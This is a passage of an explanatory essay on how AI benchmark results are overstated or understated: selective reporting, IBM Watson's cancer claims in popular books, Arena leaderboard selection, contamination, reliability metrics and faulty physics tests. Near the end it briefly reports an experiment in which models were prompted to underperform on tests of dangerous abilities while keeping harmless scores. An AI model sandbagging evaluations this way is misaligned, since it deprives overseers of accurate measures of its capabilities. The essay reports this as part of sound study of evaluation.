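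Of the 231 benchmarks found in the announcements, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. This makes models hard to compare and lets developers choose which results to publish. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and chance decides which does better on each, each model will win about ten, and both companies can truthfully publish a list of only the benchmarks their model won.

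Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents its collection of contest-style programming problems as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used the benchmark did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", while xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers also kept citing a benchmark with known faults. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions came after the report.

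Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Their data fit that view but also allow for more innocent explanations, since developers release different kinds of model, old tests become too easy, and solving a contest problem does require reasoning. The study can't show which scores companies left out, because it covers only what they published. It also excludes the longer technical documents, where companies usually put their safety results and may state more of the limitations. Only one researcher assigned each benchmark to a category, although all three discussed the results.

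Two studies of AI journalism summarised by Baack and colleagues disagree somewhat about what reporters do with such material. Nielsen, writing for the Reuters Institute in 2024, found that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims "at face value". Magalhães and Smit (2026) read coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, and found more drama than hype. Journalists treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as open to dispute. This close reading can show how reporters write about AI, but not how often their stories go further than the research behind them.

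### How much simplification is fair?

A headline has no room to describe a scoring rule, and a summary can't repeat every limitation in the paper. Some papers are also too cautious, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge, so a stronger claim in a press release may occasionally be more accurate. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large gap on a benchmark is often reasonable shorthand for a difference in ability.

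Many companies and researchers do state the limits of their results. Microsoft's ImageNet announcement repeated the paper's warning that machines still made obvious mistakes, its diagnostic announcement listed the restrictions on the doctors, and most early reports on AlphaGo kept Hassabis's word "hope". A reporter who read the announcement could usually have avoided overstating the result. The caveats still don't excuse a misleading headline above them, because many people read only the headline.

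Caveats also don't seem to reduce news coverage much. In the 2014 study, releases that qualified their causal claims got into the news at least as often as those that didn't, though few releases had any caveats. An accurate headline doesn't have to be much longer, either. "AI edges past crowdworkers at finding answers in a paragraph" is only one word longer than Fortune's headline.

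## What do popular books make of benchmark results?

Popular books reach many people who never see the original research, and they stay in print long after news stories are forgotten. In *Homo Deus*, a bestseller about humanity's future published in English in 2016, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a recent experiment in which an algorithm correctly diagnosed 90% of lung cancer cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. The figures match 2013 publicity for Watson, an IBM system famous for winning a television quiz show.

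### Where the 90% came from

Harari's source is probably a February 2013 *Wired UK* article. The trade magazine *Managed Care* quotes the article as claiming that "IBM's Watson is better at diagnosing cancer than human doctors." *Wired* attributed the two percentages to Samuel Nussbaum, chief medical officer of the health insurer WellPoint, and said they came from tests. Nussbaum had an interest in Watson's success because WellPoint was IBM's partner and the only company reselling the product.

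Other reports of Nussbaum's figures refer to treatment decisions, not diagnoses. Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson's open for healthcare business, claiming 90% accuracy*, which cites *Forbes*, refers to accurate treatment decisions in lung cancer. SiliconANGLE's *Paging Dr. Watson! IBM Puts Its AI to Work in Healthcare* (2013) credits the 90% to health professionals using Watson, not to Watson alone.

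| Account | Who or what was right 90% of the time | At what |
|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE | Health professionals with Watson's help | Treatment decisions |
| Telecare Aware, citing *Forbes* | Watson | Treatment decisions in lung cancer |
| *Wired UK* | Watson, "in tests" | Diagnosing lung cancer |
| *Homo Deus* | An algorithm, in an experiment | Diagnosing lung cancer |

Diagnosing lung cancer and choosing a treatment for it are different problems, and *Wired* wasn't alone in confusing them. *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially* (Fitzgerald, 2013), an Associated Press report on the launch, described a product to "help diagnose and treat lung cancer". Insurance Journal (2013) used almost the same text but changed the phrase to "help assess treatments".

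Confusion about what Watson did lasted for years. In 2017, Andrew Norden of IBM's health division said of Watson, "It's not making a diagnosis. That's not what we set out to do." The technology site Slashdot ran this remark under the headline *IBM Says Watson Health's AI Is Getting Really Good at Diagnosing Cancer*.

Neither percentage appears to come from a published experiment. The partners' announcement, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, says that oncologists at the first two clinics "will begin testing the product". It mentions more than 25,000 test scenarios and 1,500 real cases, but these came from a pilot of a different product, one that helped WellPoint decide whether to approve treatments.

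IBM or WellPoint may have run an internal test. Nobody can tell what the figures mean, or even whether both came from the same test, without knowing how many cases it included, which doctors took part and who decided the right answers. If "accurate" meant agreeing with the specialists who had trained Watson, for example, Watson would have had a large advantage over doctors elsewhere.

### How Watson won *Jeopardy!*

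*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which contestants race to buzz in and respond to clues. An Aventine podcast traces the project to 2004, when the IBM executive Charles Lickel saw a restaurant crowd gather around the televisions to watch Ken Jennings, who went on to win 74 games in a row.

Watson first worked out what kind of answer a clue called for, such as a person or a city. It then searched a large store of text for possible answers and used hundreds of separate programs to score the evidence for each. A statistical model trained on old clues combined these scores into p, the estimated probability that an answer was right. In the ordinary rounds, a correct response to a clue worth v dollars adds v to a player's total, and a wrong one subtracts v. The expected gain from answering is therefore

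pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v,

which is positive when p is above 50%. IBM's team also had Watson take more or fewer risks depending on the state of the game.

In February 2011, Watson finished a two-game match with $77,147. Jennings had $24,000 and Brad Rutter, another champion, had $21,600. These totals depended on speed as well as knowledge. Watson received each clue as text and could press the buzzer within milliseconds of the signal, so it often beat opponents who also knew the answer. The result was still remarkable for its time, because the clues were full of puns and indirect references, and Watson had no internet connection.

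The game suited this method because most clues had one short answer that somebody had already written down, and IBM had thousands of old clues to train on. A cancer patient, by contrast, may have several reasonable treatment options, an incomplete medical record and preferences that no textbook covers.

### Watson in cancer care

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, approached IBM after watching the match, according to Fortune. IBM's chief executive and a former IBM chairman both sat on the hospital's board. The hospital and IBM developed Watson for Oncology, which used a patient's details to label possible treatments as recommended, worth considering or not recommended.

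Watson for Oncology had less in common with the quiz champion than its name suggested. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republished a 2017 investigation by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz for STAT, a health news site, explains that the product's recommendations relied entirely on training by human experts. Doctors specified how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The software could find articles related to a treatment, but it didn't use them to work out which treatment was best. The quiz win was therefore weak evidence even for the method behind the product.

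IBM also worked with the MD Anderson Cancer Center on a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* describes the hope that the system would eventually bring the best treatment options to places without specialists. MJA InSight quotes a newspaper's prediction that Watson would take seconds to prepare treatment plans that would take human researchers weeks.

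MD Anderson stopped the project in 2016 after spending about $62 million, and never used the system to treat patients outside a pilot. An audit by the University of Texas criticised how the hospital had awarded and paid for the contracts, and found that the system didn't work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors expressly declined to judge the system's scientific basis or what it could do, though people often cite the audit as proof that Watson gave bad advice. IBM replied that the project had been a success and that the hospital could probably have put the system into use.

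STAT's 2017 investigation bears more directly on quality. Ross and Swetlitz interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts. According to Science-Based Medicine's summary, they found that IBM had released the product without fully understanding how hard it would be to use in hospitals. Doctors in Florida consulted Watson about a lung cancer patient, and it recommended a treatment they had already thought of. IBM's executives conceded that the product was in its infancy but said it was improving quickly, saved doctors time and would cover 12 cancers by the end of the year.

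A year later, STAT obtained internal IBM presentations from 2017. Medical experts working with Watson had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", as quoted in Gizmodo's *IBM Watson Reportedly Recommended Cancer Treatments That Were 'Unsafe and Incorrect'*. In one example, Watson suggested treating a man who had severe bleeding with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case, not a real patient. IBM said it had released 11 updates in the previous year and improved the product using doctors' feedback.

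The presentations also showed how Watson for Oncology was trained. According to DocCheck, a German medical site, the training data reflected the recommendations of a few experts for each type of cancer instead of the records of real patients. Such training might work well if the experts had good judgment and covered enough cases, but the system would also reproduce their habits.

### What agreement with doctors can show

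IBM's main published evidence was how often Watson agreed with doctors. Research in India reported 96% agreement on lung cancer, according to DocCheck. In another Indian study, of 638 breast cancer cases, Watson agreed with a hospital's panel of specialists 93% of the time. Watson was counted as agreeing if it either recommended the panel's choice or listed it "for consideration". This rule is lenient because a system that lists more options will agree with more doctors.

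A 2021 analysis that pooled nine such studies, with 2,463 patients, found an overall rate of about 82% under the same rule. STAT had reported a rate of about 33% at a Danish hospital, which then dropped the product. In South Korea, national health insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often suggested for breast cancer, so a low rate may reflect differences in local practice rather than medical errors by Watson.

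A high agreement rate also doesn't show that Watson helps patients. If Watson always agrees with a doctor, it hasn't changed any treatment decisions, though it may have reassured the doctor or saved time. If they disagree, someone has to find out which was right, ideally by following what happens to patients. IBM never published a randomised trial showing that Watson for Oncology helped patients live longer or better.

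Another version of Watson did offer something new. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* quotes a *New York Times* report that Watson recommended the same treatment as human experts in 99% of 1,000 cases at the University of North Carolina. The study later published from that work looked more narrowly at whether mutations in patients' tumours might make them eligible for a drug or a clinical trial. In 323 of 1,018 patients, Watson found potentially useful mutations that the experts hadn't flagged, often because a relevant trial had only recently opened. This was a good use for a program that could search more literature than any doctor, but the study didn't test whether these findings helped the patients.

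In 2022, IBM sold much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. IBM said it wanted to focus on cloud computing and its broader AI products. The sale was a commercial disappointment after billions of dollars of investment, but it is poor evidence about Watson's cancer advice because it mostly involved health data and other software. Watson for Oncology also predates the large language models that companies now use for medical questions, so none of this shows that AI can't help oncologists.

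### What other books kept, dropped and added

*Homo Deus* appeared before the Texas audit became public and before STAT's investigations, so Harari couldn't have used them. But he knew that Watson wasn't finished. Eliason's page of extracts from the book, also titled *Homo Deus*, includes a passage in which Harari writes that there will be an infinite number of doctors available "if and when you solve the technical problems hampering Watson". The American Scholar's *More Than Human* also quotes his warning to treat the book's scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies". These caveats are reasonable for his forecasts, but they don't apply to a claim that a specific experiment has already happened.

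Harari also changed the meaning of a study of jobs. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an extract from *Homo Deus*, cites Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne for a 99% probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. Frey and Osborne had estimated which occupations computers could take over within an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. Employers might not automate a job even if they could, for example because people are cheaper or the law requires a person to do it.

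In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, forecast that it would be technically possible to automate 40–50% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years, and treated actual job losses as a separate question. His main addition on AlphaGo was to describe its victories over Lee Sedol and the Chinese champion Ke Jie as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. That is a political claim about how people reacted to the matches, so it doesn't depend on whether AlphaGo could do anything besides play Go.

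*The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, opens with AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish and gives both scores correctly. It omits the dispute over the first match, which is forgivable because the second largely settled it. Kissinger and his co-authors go beyond the match results when they treat AlphaZero's unfamiliar style as a sign that AI can detect aspects of reality that people have missed. A chess program has the exact rules and can test a strategy in millions of games, which is rarely possible outside chess. Their second example, the antibiotic halicin, supports the idea better. Researchers at MIT used machine learning to identify it as a promising drug, then confirmed in the laboratory that it killed drug-resistant bacteria.

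A small error in a book can make a test hard to understand. The chapter "AI in Medicine" in Giuliano Giacaglia's *Making Things Think* (Holloway) describes a 2017 Stanford study in which a network learned to classify photographs of skin. Giacaglia includes the important detail that biopsies had confirmed about 2,000 of the diagnoses. But he lists the three categories as benign lesions, malignant lesions and "non-cancerous growths", which makes the first and third sound the same. The study's third category was "non-neoplastic" lesions, which aren't tumours and include rashes and acne.

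Robert Wachter's *The Digital Doctor* (2015) is closer to what IBM's staff claimed. Its chapter "David and Goliath" (O'Reilly) describes how the media cast "Dr. Watson" as a rival to human doctors, while people at IBM avoided that comparison. IBM's advertising was less modest, and Next Avenue describes television commercials in which Watson bantered with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan.

Harari also writes in *Homo Deus* that a robotic pharmacist in San Francisco provided two million prescriptions in its first year without a mistake. Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, describes in his book how a pharmacy robot there, apparently the same one, packed 38½ antibiotic tablets for a teenager who should have received one. A doctor had entered the dose in the wrong units, and neither the software's alerts nor the staff had stopped the order. The robot filled the order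 exactly as entered, so the case is consistent with a perfect dispensing record. But a count of dispensing errors doesn't measure the rest of a pharmacist's job, which includes noticing when an order makes no sense.

### Do sceptical books hold up better?

Books that play down AI need the same checks. Harari's extract mentions a 2004 book by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who gave truck driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. Harari replied that only ten years later, Google and Tesla were "actually making it happen". Computers did eventually take over some truck driving, but Harari also spoke too soon. The company Aurora began carrying freight in driverless trucks on a Texas motorway in 2025, nearly a decade after *Homo Deus* appeared in English.

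In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell also objected to headlines about machines that read better than people. Her criticism still holds because it was about what the test measured, though her example of a harder test, the Winograd schema, was soon out of date. A Winograd schema asks what a pronoun refers to in a sentence such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know that "they" means the councilmen, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated." Mitchell reported that the best program got about 61% of one set right, where guessing would get about 50%.

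By the end of 2019, researchers had a model that scored about 90% on the standard set. They suspected that models could guess some answers from word associations, so they built a larger set designed to remove such clues. The best model scored 79% on the new set, compared with 94% for people, and later models narrowed that gap. Mitchell was right that programs were bad at this task in 2018, but their scores did not reliably indicate how soon programs would improve.

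*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, avoids some of this trouble by separating kinds of AI. They are most sceptical of systems that predict people's futures, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and they accept that generative AI is useful and improving. One of their main examples is the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. Better language models alone don't overturn its poor results, because they don't supply the missing facts about a child's life.

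The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly in *The AI Con* (2025) that language models, which they call "synthetic text extruding machines", model the form of language without understanding it. They also argue that companies use words like "reasoning" to sell these systems. Their warning about such words is sound, for the reasons Mitchell gives, but the nickname is a poor guide to what the systems can do. Besides producing text, coding agents run programs, read the errors and correct their work, and by 2025 they were fixing most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Even if Bender and Hanna are right about understanding, deciding whether a model can do a particular task requires separate evidence.

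### Why errors last in books

A claim may look better supported in a book than in the news story it came from. A reader who sees the word "experiment" and a note number in *Homo Deus* will reasonably assume that the note cites a study. Few readers look up the note, and those who find a magazine article would then have to trace the figures to an insurance executive. Later writers may cite the book instead of the article, which adds another step between their readers and the source.

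Extracts from a book can also leave out its notes. Eliason's many pages of extracts list Harari's statements without their sources. Even the line about the robotic pharmacist appears without the city or the year, so a reader would find it hard to check.

Publishers seldom revise a book because of a single number, and a correction in one edition doesn't change the copies people already own or reach every translation. Criticism doesn't always change the author's next book. A Times Higher Education reviewer of *Homo Deus* complained that Harari had repeated a mistake from his earlier book, *Sapiens*, in how he wrote the scientific name of our species. The mistake is trivial, but critics had already pointed it out. Harari's books had sold more than 23 million copies by 2022, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), and *Sapiens* alone had appeared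 in more than 50 languages.

Accurate figures can become misleading too. Mitchell's 61% was correct when she wrote it, and anyone who buys the 2019 edition today still sees it. Narayanan and Kapoor updated their book in 2025, a year after it first appeared, but scores on some coding benchmarks have changed greatly in less than a year.

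## Which distortions recur across the fields?

Exaggerated claims about AI performance on games, scans, exams and code share a few mistakes. The same mistakes can also make an AI system look worse than it is.

| Distortion | How it exaggerates ability | How it understates ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or mismatched human baseline | The people were rushed, poorly paid or an unusually weak group | The comparison is with an imaginary person who never slips |
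| Selection of the best score | Good luck passes for ability | People share only the worst failures |
| Contamination and tuning to the test | The model has seen the answers or practised the format | The format is unfamiliar, or someone told the model to do badly |
| A ceiling reported as typical performance | One success in many tries counts as mastery | One failure in many tries counts as inability |
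| Conditions dropped in retelling | The result came from a special version or setting | The result came from an old model or a low setting |
| The name of a test taken for the ability | A high "reading" score becomes understanding | A low score on a faulty physics test becomes inability at physics |

### Weak human baselines

GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam only when compared with a group made up mostly of people who had already failed it. Claims about superhuman language skills had a similar weakness. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on natural language understanding (NLU), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a collection of English-language tasks on which Microsoft had announced in 2021 that its model outperformed people. By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard, and the leading systems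 beat it on six of the ten tasks.

On almost every task, however, the people had answered only a small part of the test. For six tasks, the human score came from 100 questions. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six points either way, so people might have matched the system on the full test.

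The way people were scored also varied. Most tasks used the majority vote of several workers, which cancels out individual slips, but one averaged the workers' separate scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Some of the official answers were wrong. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key accepted "Mass of the object" and rejected "The object's mass". A system trained on many similar items may learn the key's quirks, while people can only answer such questions as they understand them.

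Declerck and colleagues concluded there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They added that nobody had shown people were still better either, since that would have required the same fair comparison.

### Why the best of several equal models scores above their average

Suppose two models are equally good, and each is equally likely to score 68 or 72 on a test, depending on luck. Each model averages 70. A company that tests both and publishes the higher score will publish 72 unless both models scored 68, which happens a quarter of the time. Its published score will therefore average

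¾ × 72 + ¼ × 68 = 71.

With five such models the average would be about 71.9, although none of them is really better than 70.

On a real test, luck roughly follows a bell curve, and the formula becomes

expected best score ≈ true score + c × σ × √(1 − ρ).

Here σ is the typical size of the luck in one score, and ρ is the correlation between the models' luck. The number c grows slowly with the number of models tested, from about 0.56 for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. For a model with a true score of 70% on a 500-question test, σ is about 2 points. The best of ten unrelated models with that true score would score about 73%. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so picking the best one raises the score less. If ρ is 0.9, the best of ten would score only about 71%.

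*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could select scores in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a chess-style rating. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could choose which version to release and never publish the other scores. To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

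Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for. It also said that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to suggest that private testing could add about 100 points, but Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as people voted on the released model.

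Arena was right to distrust the simulation, because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But the noise between identical copies is what a developer exploits by publishing the higher score. Fresh votes are a good remedy, because they are a new test that the developer hasn't selected from. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Scores on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions can't be corrected in this way.

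Selection can inflate a score even if every developer submits just one model, because whoever tops a long leaderboard has probably been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means state of the art). For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew random samples of tasks and ranked the models on each sample. They then measured how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and adjusted for the smaller size of the samples.

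Two systems were tied for first place with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The leading 13 of the 173 systems on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart with confidence. The benchmark was still useful for rough comparisons because it could separate this group from most of the other systems.

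Statistical noise may be a bigger problem for leaderboards than private testing of extra model versions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard weren't statistically significant, even assuming nobody had tested extra versions in private.

### Contamination and practice for the test

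Some coding models had memorised answers to SWE-bench tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a clearer example, which Narayanan and Kapoor found in 2023. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added to the programming-contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the ones added later. Such a sudden break is hard to explain except by memorisation. Developers seldom help outsiders check for this problem. In another study the review cites, only nine of 30 models came with a report on how far their training data overlapped with the tests.

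Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can raise its score even if the training data doesn't include the test itself. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the Arena's questions. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

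Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment didn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. Practice can also teach a model something useful, just as training on SWE-bench-style tasks taught small models to work as agents. A developer inflates the claim when it presents skill at one kind of question as a general improvement.

### One success and success every time

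GPT-4's "perfect" score on MIT coursework counted a question as solved once any of several attempts received full marks. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. This measure is useful when wrong answers are easy to recognise and discard, as with computer-checked proofs. Someone who wants to automate a routine job may care more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

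Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which test the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times. If a model is right in c of the six runs, then

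pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from the c correct ones. A model that is right in five runs out of six has an accuracy of 83% and a pass@4 of 100%, but its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| One answer to one question is right | 96% to 98% |
| At least one of 16 answers to a family is right | 100% |
| All 16 answers to a family are right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 86% |

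These percentages don't measure performance in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Most of the models in the final comparison came out after the team finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't chosen for those models' own mistakes, though newer models may share weaknesses with older ones. About 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading an image, so the results are also weaker evidence about text-only work.

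The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its first question. Even on these questions, individuals working without calculators or other aids were right 90.8% of the time, while the best models were right on 96% to 98% of the whole set. Nobody measured how often a person would answer all 16 correctly.

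Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success regardless of the others, the chance of completing all of them is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

To complete the whole task 90% of the time, the system would need to succeed at about 99.5% of the steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on Humanity's First Exam, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have answered the same question correctly four times in a row about 91.5% of the time. It did so 97.5% of the time, because it mostly failed the same few questions on each try. Its errors on different questions were closer to independent. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of four-question families, compared with the 90.4% expected if errors on different questions were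 independent.

So the 54% figure may be far too low for a task that repeats one familiar step, and more realistic for a task with 20 different steps. If an agent catches and corrects half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing rises from 54% to 74%. If the steps get harder as the task goes on, the chance could be below 54%.

### Missing conditions and misleading names

People sometimes repeat a sound result but leave out a condition needed to interpret it. For example, a scan reader's accuracy is little help in judging a positive result unless one also knows how common the disease is. With Llama 4, the missing condition was which model Meta had tested. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the Arena's operators as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a customised version, optimised for human preference. The operators then added the publicly available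 version separately. The first rating could be accurate for the customised version but of little use in judging the model that users could download.

Arena later tightened its rules, and its April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. This also makes fresh votes a more reliable remedy, since votes for a different model can't correct an old score.

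A benchmark's name can mislead even when the test conditions are clear. "Reading comprehension" on SQuAD meant finding a phrase in a paragraph. Tests of safety and fairness have similar problems. A review by Eriksson and colleagues cites Ren and colleagues' finding that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. The review also describes four fairness benchmarks that didn't clearly define terms such as "stereotype", which makes it hard to know what a good score means.

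### Why the distortions persist

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They started with the paper by Raji and colleagues about the "everything" benchmark and followed citations to other papers mainly about benchmarks' shortcomings. Their review is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how often those problems occur.

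Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. According to one estimate in the review, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Academic researchers also have an incentive to report high scores, since a new record is easier to publish than a careful account of why a system fails. Checking a result takes time and may make it look less impressive. In one study the review cites, only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results.

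Custom also keeps weak tests in use. A benchmark may become popular because its makers introduced it alongside a successful model. Later researchers then have to report scores on it so that readers can compare their systems with earlier ones, even if another test would suit their work better.

These incentives can distort results without anyone lying. After Arena's first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Willison objected that letting developers hide the scores of rejected versions rewards them for gaming the system and deprives everyone else of useful information. Critics can have interests too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. People who build a new benchmark also have some reason to prefer low scores, since a test that every model passes attracts little attention.

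### How the same mistakes understate ability

Faulty tests can make capable models look weak. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks. On one, the grading software gave a model no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is equal. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 cases scored as errors and judged only four to be mistakes by the model.

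OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 78.7% after the corrections. But the number of questions had fallen from 202 to 116, so its correct answers fell from about 95 to about 91. Whether the higher score is justified therefore depends on whether Ansari and colleagues were right to leave out the other questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) provides independent evidence that the exam has serious faults, reporting that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

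CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, gives a cleaner comparison because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions. They repaired 29 of those 49, for instance by correcting the official answer or adding a missing assumption, and graded answers the same way before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The original score clearly understated the model's ability to solve well-defined physics problems, though neither score measures its ability to do original research.

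Poor prompting and low reasoning settings can hide ability too. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families at its highest tested setting, but in only 74.3% at its low setting. For Google's smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figure fell from 44.7% to 8.0% when it did no reasoning. Someone who tries a model once on a low setting may conclude that it can't do a task it usually does well. Models can also be instructed to hide abilities. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones.

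Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. People share absurd mistakes on social media because they are surprising, and Kelly and colleagues began their project by collecting such posts. They explain how they chose their questions, but a headline could easily leave that out. It could also turn the 86% into a claim that the best models fail 14% of easy questions. Those models gave a wrong answer only 2% to 4% of the time, even though the questions were chosen because some model had failed them.

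Relying on old results is perhaps the easiest way to underestimate AI. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues cited MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, as a test on which machines were still far behind, with people scoring 87% and the best systems 54.2%. Three years later, Kelly and colleagues began their paper with AI's recent successes, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The MathQA scores were a fair reason to doubt the systems of 2023, but they are almost no evidence of what AI could do in mathematics by late 2026.

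## When did a narrow result correctly signal a broader ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This is the best general reason to think that a score helps predict performance on tasks outside the test, even though some scores are inflated.

### The common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and explained this with a single general factor. Language models show a similar pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models.

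Factor analysis works backwards from such correlations to the factor that might explain them. In its simplest form, it treats each score as

x = λg + e.

Here x is how far a model's score lies above or below the average, g is the model's level on the common factor, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and e is everything else, including luck and skills that only this benchmark needs. If the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Suppose scores in mathematics and coding correlate at 0.72, mathematics and science at 0.63, and coding and science at 0.56. The loading for mathematics is then

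√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9,

and the loadings for coding and science are 0.8 and 0.7. Someone who knew only that a model was one standard deviation above average in mathematics would expect it to be 0.72 standard deviations above average in coding. With more benchmarks, no set of loadings fits perfectly, so software finds the closest fit. Researchers then check whether a second or third factor explains more than it would in random data.

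Zhu applied this method to 96 versions of recent models, each with scores on the same twelve benchmarks in July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

The factor could be general ability, or it could reflect something simpler, such as model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in an older set of scores was largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu's summary, adjusting those scores for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's own data, release date alone predicted about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no drop.

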